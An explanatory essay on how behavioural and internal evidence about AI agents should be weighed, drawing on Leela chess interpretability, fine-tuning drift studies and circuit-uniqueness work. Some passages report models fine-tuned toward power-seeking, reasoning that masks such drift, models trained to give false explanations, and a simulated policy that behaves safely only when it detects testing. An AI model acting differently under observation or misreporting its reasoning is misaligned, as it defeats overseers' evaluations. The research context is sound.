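If the network is cautious and plays the move with the highest score, it retreats with or without look-ahead. Someone who recorded only the move would conclude that look-ahead has no effect, yet removing it cuts the probability of the sacrifice from 27% to 5%.

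### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search program, which uses the network's move suggestions and position evaluations to explore possible continuations. Most of the research described here concerns the network alone, a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

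In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network, Leela, works out future moves before it chooses the current one. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. Each puzzle has one winning move and a known best line of play. The third move, counting both players' turns, is the player's move after the opponent's reply.

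For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the position that greatly affected Leela's output but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the correct first move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares averaged 0.55.

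One attention head, L12H12, seems to carry this information back to the current decision. It often moves information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. This connection is one of 4,096 entries in the head's attention pattern. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and usually lowered them much more than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. A probe also identified where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

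*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. The network contained some information about both, though a probe could barely detect the seventh. Cruz also examined positions with two moves of roughly equal strength. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other, which suggests that the network compares alternative lines. The results varied greatly with the type of position, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching complex patterns.

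Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela failed because they saw no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line in them. But Cruz found that attention head L12H12 could carry information about the third move of the best line even when Leela chose a different first move.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied such failures. They first posted the paper in August 2025 and have since revised it. Their main tool is a layer-by-layer readout known as the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if processing stopped early. It has three steps:

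1. Run the network normally up to the chosen layer.
2. Set the output of every later attention layer and multilayer perceptron to zero, but keep the normalization steps.
3. Feed the result to the network's ordinary policy head.

In a tournament between the readouts, deeper layers played better. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14. On the Elo scale of chess strength, layer 0 scored 609, layer 13 scored 1,670 and the full network scored 2,268.

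In some puzzles, however, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They filtered about 900,000 puzzles in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues, and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. The forgotten set included only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so Leela could follow the winning line after someone else had started it.

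In one forgotten puzzle, a queen capture forces checkmate. The network gave this move a probability of 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the final output, where a queen retreat was the most likely move at 37%. This is typical of forgotten puzzles. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and the network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

The researchers then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten set. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The square where the third move lands mattered in the middle and late layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered in the layers after that. Zeroing the single attention entry in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the checkmate example, it cut the move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes for the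 third move were up to 79% accurate, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten set, so some of the gap may come from the positions themselves.

Look-ahead therefore still raises the correct move's score in many puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In these puzzles, as in the middle row of the numerical example, removing look-ahead would make the correct move even less likely.

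### The late shift toward safe play

To find out what outweighs look-ahead, Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would change features of the position, such as the safety of the player's king. They took numerical definitions of these features from an older chess program, Stockfish 8. For a feature c, a layer's preference is

Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

where π(m) is the readout's probability for move m and the sum runs over all legal moves. If a readout gives 60% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8.

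Across 10,000 positions from ordinary computer chess games, late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats, and gave less weight to creating threats and exposing the opponent's king. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the network's last multilayer perceptron.

These findings are correlational, so the researchers also steered the network. They found the direction in the activations that most increased the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, averaged over positions from ordinary games, then pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved, or about 1.5% of its earlier successes. With the same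 setting, it solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. The unedited network fails every puzzle in that set, so steering could not cause any losses there.

Steering in random directions helped much less, but the steering may do more than stop an override. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer's readout had solved. Many winning moves in puzzles are sacrifices, so an edit that favors risky moves could help even when the network has not found the answer. The researchers checked whether the features they steered were just markers for captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves. These associations explained part of the effect, but steering against the concern with threats worked better than they would predict.

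Another result fits the override account more closely. Steering at layer 2 left the readouts at intermediate layers close to those of the unedited network. For the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds came in the final layer. The steering mainly changed what the final layer did and did not produce a much stronger solution earlier.

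Caution is therefore a plausible cause of many of these errors. But the experiments do not show which components implement it, and the Stockfish 8 features are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents.

Leela's training teaches the policy head to match how often a search visits each move, rather than to predict puzzle solutions. To check whether this search would also favor the quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues ran it on every forgotten puzzle with its original training settings. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favored the solution. The network was probably applying a habit that works in most positions to ones where it does not.

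### Whether the network had the answer

Reading out a move from a middle layer amounts to removing all the later layers. The agent never plays with this shortened network, and the policy head receives activations that it did not train on. The readout procedure might therefore produce a correct move that the agent itself had not found.

Some puzzles could also count as forgotten by luck, because the correct move has to rank first at only one of 14 intermediate layers. If each layer had an independent 5% chance of ranking it first by luck, at least one layer would do so in about half of all puzzles (1 − 0.95^14). Neighboring layers usually give similar answers, so the actual rate would be lower, but probably not zero.

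In the checkmate example, the winning capture already ranked first at layer 0, with a probability of 46%. The three moves ranked below it were also queen captures. The readout at that layer probably favored captures in general, and the winning move happened to be one.

This objection doesn't apply to the patching results, because the researchers let all the later layers run and measured the final output. The results show that information about the third move supports the correct first move in the full network, but not that look-ahead is why the correct move ranks first in a readout.

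Sandmann and colleagues tested that link separately. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. They then zeroed attention entries and read out layer 13 again:

| Attention entries set to zero | Correct move no longer first |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead entry in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other entries in L12H12 | 9.8% |
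| The strongest other entry in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead entries in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other entry in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

L13H3 partly backs up L12H12, and look-ahead information may reach the decision by other routes too, so 44.4% is a minimum. In the other puzzles, the correct move may have ranked first because of look-ahead information from one of these alternative routes or because of a simpler cue.

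The value head's estimates give reason to doubt that the network had fully solved these puzzles. The player's estimated chance of winning averaged 21.6% in forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. Once the winning move was played, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rose to 75.6%. In the checkmate example, it rose from 1.4% to 99.8%. Before the move, neither of the network's two outputs indicated a won position.

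Sandmann and colleagues explain that the value head learns to predict the results of Leela's own play, so its estimate should be low when the policy head is unlikely to choose the winning move. To check this, they averaged the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighted by the probability of each move. The average was 23.0%, close to the 21.6% for the original positions. The low probability of the winning move therefore largely explains the low estimate, which adds little evidence against look-ahead. The explanation fits the checkmate example less well. A 5.8% chance of playing a move with a 99.8% chance of winning implies an estimate of at least 5.8%, about four times the value head's 1.4%.

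Extra search recovers nearly all forgotten puzzles, but this is weak evidence about what the network computed in its first pass. The table shows how often the engine found the correct move, depending on which layer suggested moves to the search.

| Search budget, in positions | Final layer suggests moves | Layer 13 suggests moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
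| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The search tries moves and runs the network again on the resulting positions. Its success shows that the network can usually recognize a win after the winning move has been played, which is easier than finding that move in advance. Layer 13's advantage is also partly due to the researchers choosing puzzles that the final layer got wrong and some earlier layer got right.

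On solved puzzles, layer 13 chose the correct move only 76.7% of the time without search. Together with the tournament ratings, this suggests that the last layer does much more than reject answers that earlier layers have already reached. It usually improves the choice of move, but makes it worse in forgotten puzzles.

In many of these puzzles, Leela computes information about the winning line, which raises the winning move's score, but later processing favors another move more. Most of the evidence for this comes from patching and the attention experiments, since the readout alone could not establish it. It is therefore too strong to say, as a general description, that Leela solves these puzzles and then discards the solution. Forgotten puzzles also appear in several other Leela networks, but the causal tests covered only one network.

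### Language models whose reasoning masks a change

A related disagreement can arise in a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) examined how fine-tuning causes disposition drift, a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests. The study compared a model's activations before reasoning with its answers afterward.

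Kaplan fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. The share of subtly harmful answers varied between versions. Kaplan then asked each version 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would take resources or powers beyond what its task required. Another language model judged the replies and counted them as aligned only if they declined the extra resources or powers. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned replies relative to a version fine-tuned entirely on correct advice.

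Kaplan used a direction that separates power-seeking responses from others. The internal reading is how far fine-tuning moved the activations along this direction, measured at a middle layer with reasoning off. The table gives this shift as a percentage of the shift in the version trained only on harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Internal reading | Drift with reasoning off, in points | Drift with reasoning on, in points |
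|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan detected no drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. When 25% were harmful, the internal reading had already moved by 20% of the full shift, but this early shift is uncertain because two versions trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift. The internal shift was clear by the time 50% of the answers were harmful.

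With reasoning off, the answers and the internal reading agreed well. At 75% harmful, both had moved 71% of the way to their values at 100%. The conflict therefore arises only when we compare activations before reasoning with answers after it. That comparison assumes that the state before reasoning determines the answer, whatever the model writes in between.

A little reasoning masked most of the drift. In a separate experiment, the version trained on 75% harmful answers drifted by −20.9 points without reasoning and −4.7 after 256 tokens of it. Filler of the same length, such as repeated dots, also seemed to mask some of the drift, but Kaplan is less certain of this. The aligned answers apparently did not hide misaligned reasoning, because misaligned reasoning led to an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies.

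Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning mainly changed the model's direct answers, because the training examples contained no reasoning. Alternatively, reasoning may restore the effect of the model's original safety training. Reasoning also brought every version closer to the maximum score, which left less room for differences, but this is unlikely to hide a drift of 30 points.

The 90% threshold also depends partly on the procedure. In the main experiment, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut off the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points was detectable at 75% harmful.

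The internal reading is a poor measure of harm on its own. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as the harmful content then did, yet the resulting model was no more likely to seek extra resources or powers. Comparing that model only with the original might have led someone to conclude wrongly that the training had made it dangerous. The correct advice wasn't entirely harmless, since the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points with reasoning off. But refusal is a different behavior from power-seeking, and the comparison was exploratory.

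Kaplan also did not edit the power-seeking direction, so the study does not show that this direction affects the answers. The best evidence that training changed the model's tendencies is its behavior when answering with reasoning off.

### Computing an answer and acting on it

Behavioral evidence shows what an agent does under the tested conditions. Without search, Leela plays the wrong move in a forgotten puzzle, even if its middle layers favor the correct one. With reasoning on, the version of Qwen trained on 75% harmful answers nearly always declines extra powers, regardless of its activations before it started reasoning.

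Internal evidence establishes what the agent computes before it acts if interventions confirm it, as they do for Leela's look-ahead. It can also suggest where behavior might change. Leela's late shift toward caution suggested an edit that recovered the solutions to most forgotten puzzles. Kaplan found the drift in Qwen's answers after switching off its reasoning, and Qwen's internal readings had already shifted by then.

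A suggestion like this still needs a behavioral test. Qwen's readings did not show that reasoning kept the drift out of its answers, and the larger shift after training on correct advice did not come with more power-seeking.

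## Which evidence should decide

When behavioral and internal evidence disagree, a researcher should choose which to trust based on the exact claim, rather than always trusting the behavior or always trusting interventions on questions of mechanism. This works only if the researcher states the claim before seeing the results.

### Behavior has the last word

The case for deferring to behavior has two premises and a conclusion:

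1. The purpose of an internal account of an agent is to explain its actions.
2. An account that predicts the wrong actions fails at that purpose.
3. Therefore, when an internal account conflicts with behavior, the behavior decides.

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, defend a milder view. They want developers to study AI agents as biologists study animals, by changing the environment and analyzing the actions that follow. They consider research on network internals complementary. They think it can support strong causal claims about a system, but that those claims are hard to turn into descriptions of behavior that hold across environments.

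If two policies have the same performance score but differ in some property, such as their strategy, the score does not identify that property. A behavioral test adds a measurement of the agent's actions that differs whenever the property differs. In one comparison, a simple oscillator that moved a robot's legs without using any sensors was competitive with trained walking policies on the usual benchmarks. When noise was added to the sensors, the trained policies got much worse, while the oscillator kept working. Behavior alone can therefore show whether a policy uses its sensors.

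If internal evidence explains actions, it should also help to predict them. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pando* on 720 small language models. They trained each model to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a particular car. Every question listed ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. Another language model saw the trained model's answers to ten random questions, guessed the rule and predicted the answers to 90 more. In some conditions it also received the output of one tool for examining the trained model's internals.

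When the models gave no explanations, predictions from the ten answers alone were 75.0% accurate. Relevance patching, which traces an answer back through the network to estimate how much each fact contributed, raised accuracy to 79.7%, and a simpler gradient method raised it to 77.9%. Four other internal tools did not improve accuracy. When the researchers had trained the models to explain their rules truthfully, asking for the explanation gave the highest accuracy, 81.8%. When they had trained the models to give false explanations, asking lowered accuracy to 73.1%, while relevance patching still reached 78.7%.

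The useful tools measured what the answer depended on. In a subset of the models, whether the rule used a fact explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores. Another 47% of the logit lens's variation reflected only which fact was being scored. Most of the tools thus measured what was in the question rather than what the model based its decision on.

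Even the successful tools added little to a good analysis of behavior. A program that used only the ten answers, but knew that the rule was a decision tree, scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones. The predictor also could not choose its questions. A tester who can change one fact at a time can often observe directly what relevance patching estimates. Internal access helped more when behavioral data were scarce. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching improved accuracy by about 10 points. This benefit may matter for physical robots, because every trial takes time.

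The best objection to letting behavioral evidence decide is that tests are finite and some agents can recognize them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, simulated two policies that cross a grid containing lava. The first always avoids the lava. The second avoids it only when guardrails are in view, and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut. Every test layout had guardrails, and the first policy failed in 0.009% of test episodes and the second in 0.008%. More tests with guardrails would not have revealed the difference, but when guardrails appeared only half the time, the failure rates were 0.024% for the first policy and 48.4% for the second.

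A defender of behavioral evidence can reply that the tester should have removed the guardrails. Santos-Grueiro's own mathematics supports this reply. Let I be the information, in nats, that the agent's observations carry about whether it is in a test. Let V be the largest difference between testing and deployment in the probability of any set of actions. Then

V ≤ √(2I)

If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1. If the observations carry no information about testing, the agent's overall distribution of actions must be the same in both settings. Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures, because 1,000 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

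The reply works for claims about behavior, as long as the tester can make tests realistic or guess which cues to vary. Internal evidence can suggest those cues, but Santos-Grueiro points out that researchers must still show that an internal feature reflects dependable behavior and not a response specific to the test.

The second premise also needs a limit, because a correct account of one mechanism can still lead to a wrong prediction if another mechanism outweighs it. This happened when Leela's look-ahead favored a winning move that the network did not play. The wrong prediction refutes the claim that look-ahead determines the move, but the network may still look ahead.

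### Interventions have the last word on mechanism

The second position is narrower, because it concerns only how an agent produces its actions:

1. Two networks can act alike on every tested input and still compute their actions differently.
2. Behavior on those inputs therefore cannot show which mechanism a network has.
3. Interventions can, if the mechanisms respond differently to the same edit.
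4. Therefore, interventions decide claims about mechanism.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activations of chosen units with those from a run on another sequence and checked whether the network's answer changed to match that sequence. The smallest set of units that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They found similar differences in larger models. Three language models from one family named countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed two attention heads to carry the answer and the others needed three.

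No behavioral test can distinguish two networks that act identically in every situation. In Cherep and colleagues' terms, φ differs between the networks, but any measurement B taken from their actions must be the same.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that such differences matter for evaluating a model, because one mechanism may be sound while another is a shortcut that fails in new conditions. They would use internal evidence for evaluation only if the claims based on it are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including probing and sparse autoencoders, currently meets all three standards.

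One of their examples shows why prediction matters. A translation model chooses a masculine Spanish word for "doctor", and one neuron causes the choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either the profession or the gender. Editing it would produce a masculine word under both readings. Trying the model on texts about female doctors or male nurses could distinguish the two readings, so testing even a claim about a neuron may require new situations.

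The objection to this position is that several mechanisms can fit the same internal evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, there were about 536 consistent ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

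The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted, with a combined 159 mappings onto the network for which every interchange intervention gave the predicted output. When they repeated the study with other networks and logic gates, the number of explanations grew with network size, and no network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

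This problem also occurs in larger networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds structurally different circuits with the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of chosen groups of neurons in pre-trained language models, and reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

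Many of these findings are compatible, which partly answers the objection. Each of the 85 circuits is enough to compute XOR by itself, and all 85 claims of sufficiency can be true together. They conflict only with the claim that one of the circuits is *the* circuit for XOR.

Different interventions can also rule out some of the remaining accounts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which units A and B are each sufficient, like h1 and h2 in the toy agent. Preferring the smallest circuit does not help, because a circuit with only A and one with only B are equally small. Zeroing A in the full network never changes the output, although it sometimes would if the circuit contained only A. This rules out the account with only A, and zeroing B rules out the account with only B in the same way, which leaves the account that includes both.

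More edits will not always narrow the explanations to one. The 159 mappings already passed every interchange intervention defined by their algorithms. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out of an explanation. If two explanations still predict the same result for every possible edit, the researcher should report both. Behavioral evidence cannot distinguish between them, since both already predict the behavior correctly.

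Méloux and colleagues also consider whether uniqueness matters if an explanation is good enough for prediction or control. In reply to a similar view, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on one task justifies confidence elsewhere only if it rules out rival accounts that would succeed on that task and fail elsewhere. A developer may not need to rule out these rivals to steer a robot in one warehouse, but does need to in order to know whether the same edit will work in other warehouses.

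### The claim decides

On the third position, neither kind of evidence has general authority. A test can decide a claim only if the claim implies something about the test's result, and different claims about the same component have different implications. So the claim determines which evidence should decide. Five kinds of claim come up most often. Three call for interventions: patching from a matched run tests whether the agent uses a variable, ablation tests whether a component is necessary, and patching the component into a run that lacks the behavior, or ablating everything else, tests whether it is sufficient. The other two call for behavioral tests:

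- Prediction: the agent will act in a certain way in new situations. The best test is its behavior in situations that played no part in forming the prediction.
- Capability: the agent can do something under some conditions. Repeated success under any conditions establishes this. Failure does not refute it, as Cherep and colleagues note from the history of research on animal intelligence.

Work on refusal by He and colleagues shows why claims of necessity and sufficiency need separate experiments. In five language models, removing one direction from the activations cut refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%, so refusal normally required that direction. Adding a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests, so that direction was sufficient for refusal.

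Similar-sounding claims can also require very different amounts of testing. A researcher needs only one example to show that some set of two attention heads is enough for a task, but has to test every set of one or two heads to show that none is enough. In the same study, ruling out each head individually in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000.

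The objection to letting the claim decide which evidence counts is that a researcher can then excuse any failed prediction. Suppose a researcher claims that a component controls a robot's turns. Ablating it has no effect, so the researcher says they meant that the component is sufficient for turning, not necessary. Patching it into other runs has no effect either, so the researcher says that it merely "represents" the turn. Each time, the researcher switches to a claim that the latest experiment did not test, so no result ever counts against them.

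The remedy is to specify the claim before running the experiment, along with the edit, the measure, the positive control and the result that would refute the claim. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* does part of this by predicting where a patch will send the robot's arm, so a reach to the wrong place counts against the hypothesis.

Researchers need to specify the method as well as the claim before seeing the results. Reasonable methods can give different answers, so a researcher who chooses the method afterwards can pick one that gives the conclusion they want. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits often does not hold up when the analysis is changed in defensible ways.

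Choosing among many candidates creates a similar risk. He and colleagues examined the common practice of measuring many possible circuits on the same prompts and declaring success if any of them passes a threshold. This practice led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. Using their own procedure, which controls the error rate, they accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 tests on language models. They then registered 223 claims about other models before testing them, with a forecast of how many interventions each would take. They confirmed 220, and for 89% of these the number of interventions was within the forecast range.

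Setting the rules in advance also prevents a researcher from overinterpreting a failure. Han and colleagues decided beforehand that they would interpret their steering experiment only if the method could change a language model's answer at the point where the model writes it. The method changed none of 400 answers, so by their rule the experiment was uninterpretable. Without the rule, the result could have been mistaken for evidence that the model does not use the direction.

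Researchers can still revise a claim after an experiment refutes it, and often should, but the revised claim needs new evidence and the original remains refuted. With that condition, the third position keeps what is right in the other two. Behavioral evidence settles what the agent does, and interventions decide between mechanisms that predict different results.

### How much a null result should count

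Even the right kind of test can give weak evidence. A positive result from a well-controlled intervention is usually stronger evidence than a null result, because there are more ways to miss a real effect than to produce a false one. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much stronger it is.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent uses a component. If the agent does not use it, an ablation test has a 95% chance of giving a null. Let h be the chance of a null if the agent does use it, for example because another component can do the same job. After a null, the probability that the agent uses the component is

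P(used | null) = 0.5h / (0.5h + 0.5 × 0.95) = h / (h + 0.95)

These rates are illustrative. If redundancy hides 60% of real effects, a null result lowers the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.39 (0.6/1.55). If it hides 5%, the probability falls to 0.05.

A positive result is more robust than a null. With the same rates, a positive result raises the probability to about 0.89, or 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), when redundancy makes the test miss 60% of real effects, and to 0.95 when the test misses 5%. In the first case, a positive result multiplies the odds by 8, while a null divides them by only about 1.6. In the second case, each changes the odds by a factor of 19. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a positive result is the stronger evidence whenever the test misses between 5% and 95% of real effects.

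This depends on false positives being rare. Suppose a crude edit does so much damage that it changes the action for 40% of the components the agent doesn't use, and for 40% of those it does use. A positive result then leaves the probability that the agent uses the component at 0.5. An edit should therefore be compared with random edits of the same size.

Repeating the same ablation in more mazes does not help much against redundancy, since a backup that hid the effect the first time will probably hide it again. Ablating the likely backups at the same time helps more, because it lowers h, the chance that the test misses a component that matters. A researcher can estimate h by running the test on components that other evidence has already shown to matter and calculating the fraction it misses.

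### From a disagreement to a test

The table applies the third position to the main patterns of disagreement.

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely explanations | Test that separates them | Evidence that decides each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read a variable, but the action does not follow it | The agent does not use it; the agent uses it in another form; something else outweighs it | Copy activations from matched runs that differ only in the variable, and record action scores as well as actions | Availability: the probe. Use: the controlled intervention. What the agent does: behavior |
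| Editing along a probe's direction has no effect | Wrong direction, layer or strength; the agent does not use the variable | Try an edit of similar size that is known to work, check that the change reaches later layers, and derive a new direction from matched runs | Use: the intervention, but a null counts only if the control works |
| Behavior depends on a variable, but ablating a component that carries it has no effect | Redundancy; self-repair; an idle copy | Ablate likely backups together with the component, and hold later components at their original values | Dependence on the variable: behavior. Necessity of the component: the single ablation. Its use: the joint test and its contribution in the intact run |
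| An internal edit changes the action, but changing the situation does not | A route the intact agent does not use; paths that cancel; too few situations tested | Patch the whole state, hold one path fixed while changing the variable, and look for natural inputs that activate the route | What the edit can cause: the intervention. What the agent ordinarily does: behavior |
| The network seems to find the right answer but takes another action | A later influence outweighs the answer; the readout created an answer the agent had not found | Disrupt the proposed mechanism, let all later layers run, and record the right action's score | Performance: behavior. Presence of the mechanism: the intervention. Capability: behavior under conditions that weaken the suspected override |

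### A worked case

An invented delivery robot has a camera and a laser scanner. Its engineers record 180 pairs of doorway scenes. In each pair, the robot stops when a person stands in the doorway and drives on when it is empty. In the layers that process the camera image, a probe finds a direction that distinguishes scenes with a person from empty ones with 96% accuracy. But when the engineers copy the activations along this direction from each empty scene into its paired scene with a person, the robot drives on in only 6 of the 180 scenes. One engineer concludes that the robot doesn't use the direction. Another replies that it must, because the robot stops for people.

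They first agree to test the claim that the direction helps make the robot stop. With any backup disabled, they will compare how often the robot drives on when they copy the direction and when they copy a random direction of the same size. They will accept the claim if the first rate is at least 30 percentage points higher, and reject it if the difference is below 5 points and the positive control works. Anything in between will leave the question open.

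The case looks like the table's third pattern, but a badly chosen edit would give the same result. As a positive control, the engineers edit the same layer along a direction that indicates a closed door. This makes the robot drive toward the door in 150 of 180 scenes, so such an edit can change its action. They also check the later camera layers, where new probes now indicate an empty doorway in 170 of the 180 scenes with a person. Where the network later combines camera and scanner data, the activations still indicate that something is in the way.

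This points to the scanner. Replacing only the scanner's activations with those from the empty scene makes the robot drive on in 9 of 180 scenes. Also copying the camera direction raises this to 158, while using a random camera direction instead gives 11. The copied direction therefore makes the robot drive on in 147 more scenes than the random one, a difference of about 82 percentage points, so the claim passes.

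With the illustrative rates from before, the first null result lowers the probability that the robot uses the direction from 0.5 to 0.39. If the joint test misses only 5% of real effects, its positive result then raises the probability from 0.39 to 0.92, whereas a second null result would have lowered it to 0.03.

The scanner's layers receive nothing from the camera, so they cannot have responded to the camera edit. The robot therefore has ordinary redundancy, not self-repair. The first null result was correct, but it showed only that the robot can stop without the camera direction when the scanner works.

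The engineers have not yet tested the robot with a person leaning into the doorway above the scanner's beam, where only the camera can detect them. They can now predict that the robot will stop, and that copying the camera direction from an empty scene will be enough to make it drive on. They set up 100 such scenes. The unedited robot stops in 94, and the edit alone makes it drive on in 88 of those. In the 6 scenes where it doesn't stop, the unedited robot drives toward the person, a failure that no edit had revealed. Those 6 scenes matter more for judging whether the robot is safe at that doorway than anything the engineers have learned about its activations.
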